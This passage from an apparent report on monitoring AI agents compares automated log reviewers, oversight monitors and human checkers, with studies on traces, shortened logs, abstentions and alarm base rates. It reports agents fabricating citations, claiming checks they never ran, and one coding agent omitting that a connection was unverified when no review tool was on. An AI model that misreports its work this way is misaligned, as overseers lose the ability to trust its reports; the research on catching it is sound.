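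Sauron's most distinctive feature, its separate check of each claim, contributed less than the trace did. In a smaller test, removing that check lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Removing the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. So a company that can make only one improvement should give its reviewer the trace. The grader that gave full marks to the false account of the Dugdale and Estabrook texts had not compared the account with the work it described.

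### Inserted faults and real errors

Sanayei and colleagues also built 637 pairs of runs, each with a clean version and a faulty one. They made some faulty versions by deleting a tool call and others by adding a claim about something the agent never did.

| Reviewer | What it could inspect besides the final answer | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Trace and final state | 97% | 2% |
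| Autorubric | Nothing | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with trace | Trace | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with trace | Trace and final state | 74% | 7% |

Without the trace, Autorubric raised more false alarms on clean runs than it caught faults. Both competing systems improved greatly when given the trace, but they still missed many conflicts between the agent's actions and the contents of the files.

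The 97% is probably too optimistic for ordinary use, because each test gave the reviewer a single criterion aimed at the inserted fault. Sauron did worse on TRAIL, a collection of 148 real traces in which people had marked 841 errors of 21 kinds. On average, it found 73% of the marked locations in traces of general research questions and 43% in traces of software repairs. It got both the location and the kind of error right for only 44% and 10%, respectively. The two rival reviewers did worse than Sauron.

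The first test is closer to what happens when a company asks its reviewer narrow questions, such as whether a tool returned page 12 before the decision, while the second is closer to asking whether anything is wrong with a log.

### Planned, attempted and done

An automated reviewer can find the right entry in a trace and still misread it. In one of the tests in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) instruct the model that scores evidence to distinguish between the two states in each of four pairs. The examples in the table are invented.

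| States | Example of the first | Example of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Planned or executed | "I will check the register" | A call to the register tool |
| Attempted or succeeded | A request for the audit report | The report's text in the result |
| Read or modified | Opening Northmere's supplier record | Changing the credit limit in it |
| Claimed or actual verification | "I confirmed that no accounts are overdue" | A check that could have revealed an overdue invoice |

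A program can often settle the first three from the type of call and its result. The fourth is harder because a check can run and succeed without testing anything. In one case, the coding agent Codex tested a connection to an outside service and every test passed, but the software had reused stored replies and never contacted the service. Codex reported that the live connection remained unverified when the researchers' review tool was on, but didn't mention the problem when it was off. The researchers ran each of five such cases only once with the tool and once without, so the cases are examples and don't measure the tool's effect.

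The four distinctions come from a test based on 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In each session, the user later objected to something the agent had done. A monitoring model received the record up to that point and had to name the decision the user most needed to check, citing one or two entries as evidence. Given the raw record, the eight models cited at least one correct entry in 34% to 55% of sessions. When a program first grouped the entries by task, linking each request to the actions and replies that followed, the range rose to 37% to 61%. For three of the models, the average score on raw records fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest.

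Those sessions all contained a decision worth raising, so to measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that contained none. With grouped records, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 94% of the sessions with such a decision and 84% of those without, so its alarms barely help distinguish the two. GLM-5.3 raised alarms in 54% and 16%, so it misses more, but its alarms are worth reading. Detection rates alone would have made Luna look like the better monitor.

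### When somebody shortens the log

Reviewers often receive a shortened log, because the full one is too long or another agent did part of the work. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested what this does to their verdicts. They took 2,203 cases from four benchmarks and had seven models judge each one with the full record and then with some steps hidden. They hid steps in three ways:

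- One higher-level action replaced several tool calls.
- A block of work appeared as a task delegated to another agent.
- A marker replaced the earlier history.

The reviewers lost 31.0%, 30.9% and 20.3% of their correct verdicts respectively, meaning that they switched to a wrong verdict or no longer gave one. The researchers hid steps behind markers instead of summarizing them in prose, so the experiment doesn't cover the false statements that a summary might add.

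Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test with two models, restoring only the names and order of the tool calls recovered 34% to 54%. Asking again with the same shortened log recovered 23% to 33%, so some of the loss comes from the models' inconsistent answers rather than missing evidence.

Hiding steps made reviewers too lenient far more often than too strict. On the two benchmarks with a clear good or bad verdict, models that judged directly approved 41.3% of the bad runs they had correctly rejected when they saw the full record, but rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had approved. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the Northmere trace, because the citation of page 12 looks normal if an export program hides the failed download and the truncated one.

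### Why abstentions need their own column

A reviewer's instructions strongly affect whether it guesses or abstains when steps are missing. Sheshanarayana and Goli compared four sets of instructions. The table covers the cases in which one action replaced several tool calls. Its first two columns of figures are shares of the verdicts that were correct when the reviewer had the full record. The last column is a separate calculation from those figures.

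| Instructions to the reviewer | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Wrong, as a share of verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% | 15.9% |
| First decide whether the evidence is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% | 13.9% |
| Ask for hidden steps if necessary | 17.5% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Decide on sufficiency, then audit that judgement | 9.4% | 39.9% | 15.6% |

The reviewer with the extra audit has by far the highest error rate if abstentions count as errors, at 49% against 16% for direct judgement. It has the lowest, at 9%, if abstentions stay in the total but don't count as errors. When abstentions are left out entirely, the two are about equally accurate. These comparisons are rough because each reviewer started from a different set of correct verdicts.

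Abstentions also call for a different response than wrong verdicts do. A wrong verdict means the reviewer needs better instructions or a better model, while an abstention may mean that someone has to find a missing page. Counting justified abstentions as errors would reward reviewers for guessing.

Sauron can't abstain, so if it runs out of time or money before deciding on a criterion, it marks the criterion "not met" and adds a note that evidence is missing. Sanayei and colleagues call this default conservative, but whether it is depends on the wording of the criterion. An undecided case counts against the agent if the criterion is "the agent opened every source it cites", but in its favor if the criterion is "the agent cited an invented source". In their main test, only two of the 65 disagreements came from an exhausted budget. A company that copies the design should export the note with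 the verdict, because without it readers could mistake an unverified citation for a fabricated or a sound one.

A useful report on an automated reviewer gives the share of citations the reviewer decided, the error rate among those decisions, and the share of abstentions for which evidence was missing. The share decided is necessary because a reviewer that always abstains never makes an error.

### How often is an alarm right?

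The estimate for CiteTracer, with about eight false alarms for every invented reference caught, is one case of a general rule. Let $p$ be the share of citations that are fabricated, $d$ the share of those that the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of sound citations that it wrongly flags. Then

$$P(\text{fabricated} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

Take a detector with $d = 0.91$ and $f = 0.04$, and give it 10,000 citations.

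| Share fabricated | Fabricated citations | Caught | Sound citations flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 70 | 64 | 397 | 14% |
| 3.5% | 350 | 319 | 386 | 45% |
| 13.3% | 1,330 | 1,210 | 347 | 78% |

The detector is the same in every row, and only the share of fabricated citations in its input differs. As a company improves its agents, a growing share of its alarms will therefore be false, and its staff may start to ignore them just as the remaining errors become harder to spot.

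The table is only an illustration, because its rates come from different studies and nobody has measured them together. The 91% and 4% are Basu's results for several kinds of inserted errors, not only invented citations. The 0.7% is Jeong's figure for invented biomedical identifiers, and the 3.5% and 13.3% are the published rates of invented links for two older research agents from OpenAI and Google.

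Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms when fabricated citations are rare. With Sauron's rates for inserted faults (97% detected, 2% false alarms), only about one alarm in four would be right if 0.7% of citations were fabricated. Alarms can also be unreliable when errors are common, as GPT-5's were in the legal benchmark LePhantomCite.

### What people add, and what they miss

People have to check the alarms that automated reviewers raise, and people are slow and make mistakes too. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tried to make it easier for people to check agents that browse the web. They first labelled 96 recorded runs by hand. The runs averaged about 12 steps, and only a quarter of all steps mattered for verifying the answer.

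HANSEL uses a language model to select the pages behind an agent's answer, then opens them as live web pages with the agent's searches and filters restored and the relevant text highlighted. If the agent answered without consulting any page, HANSEL has nothing to display, which makes the gap obvious. It selected 182 of the 211 pages that people had marked as evidence, plus 45 that they had not marked. Of the 532 passages it highlighted, 86 were irrelevant or not visible on the page, in some cases because the text came from the model's own reasoning instead of the page.

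Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half with HANSEL and half with an ordinary list of links. Both versions included the agent's steps, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | With links | With HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the participant got the answer right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
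| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL made people faster and much more confident, but the study found no significant improvement in accuracy, though with so few participants it could easily have missed a modest one. When the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL still failed to submit the right answer about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct. So companies shouldn't automatically treat human verdicts as the truth when they evaluate their software.

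### Choosing citations for people to check

A company should have a person check every citation that a costly or irreversible decision depends on, whatever the software found. For the rest, a person can check a random sample from each of three groups: citations the software flagged, passed or left undecided. Checking only the flagged citations would reveal false alarms but not the fabrications the software missed.

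Suppose 0.7% of 10,000 citations are fabricated, and the detector that catches 91% of fabrications and wrongly flags 4% of other citations decides every case. It flags 461 citations. At HANSEL's 130 seconds each, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours and find about 64 fabrications. The reviewers then check a random 300 of the 9,539 citations that passed and find nothing wrong.

When a random sample of $n$ items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper limit at 95% confidence). For this sample, that is 1%, or about 95 missed fabrications. The overall fabrication rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.6%, and the detector may have caught only 40% of the fabrications.

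Measuring the catch rate takes less work with planted errors. If the company adds 100 invented citations to copies of old logs and the detector catches 91, the true catch rate for such errors is probably between 84% and 95%. The planted citations should imitate fabrications that earlier audits confirmed, because crude ones are too easy to catch.

It also matters how the company draws its sample. One failed download can spoil every citation to the same file, so errors cluster within logs. If a sample takes $m$ citations from each log, and $\rho$ measures how strongly errors within a log go together (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), the sample is worth roughly

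$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent citations. With 15 citations from each of 20 logs and $\rho = 0.2$, a sample of 300 is worth only about 79. Taking one citation from each of 300 logs avoids the problem, although the reviewers then have to open many more logs.

The people who check the sample should receive flagged and passed citations mixed together, without the software's verdicts, so that a flag doesn't influence their judgement. The sample should also include a few of the planted errors, to measure how many the checkers miss.
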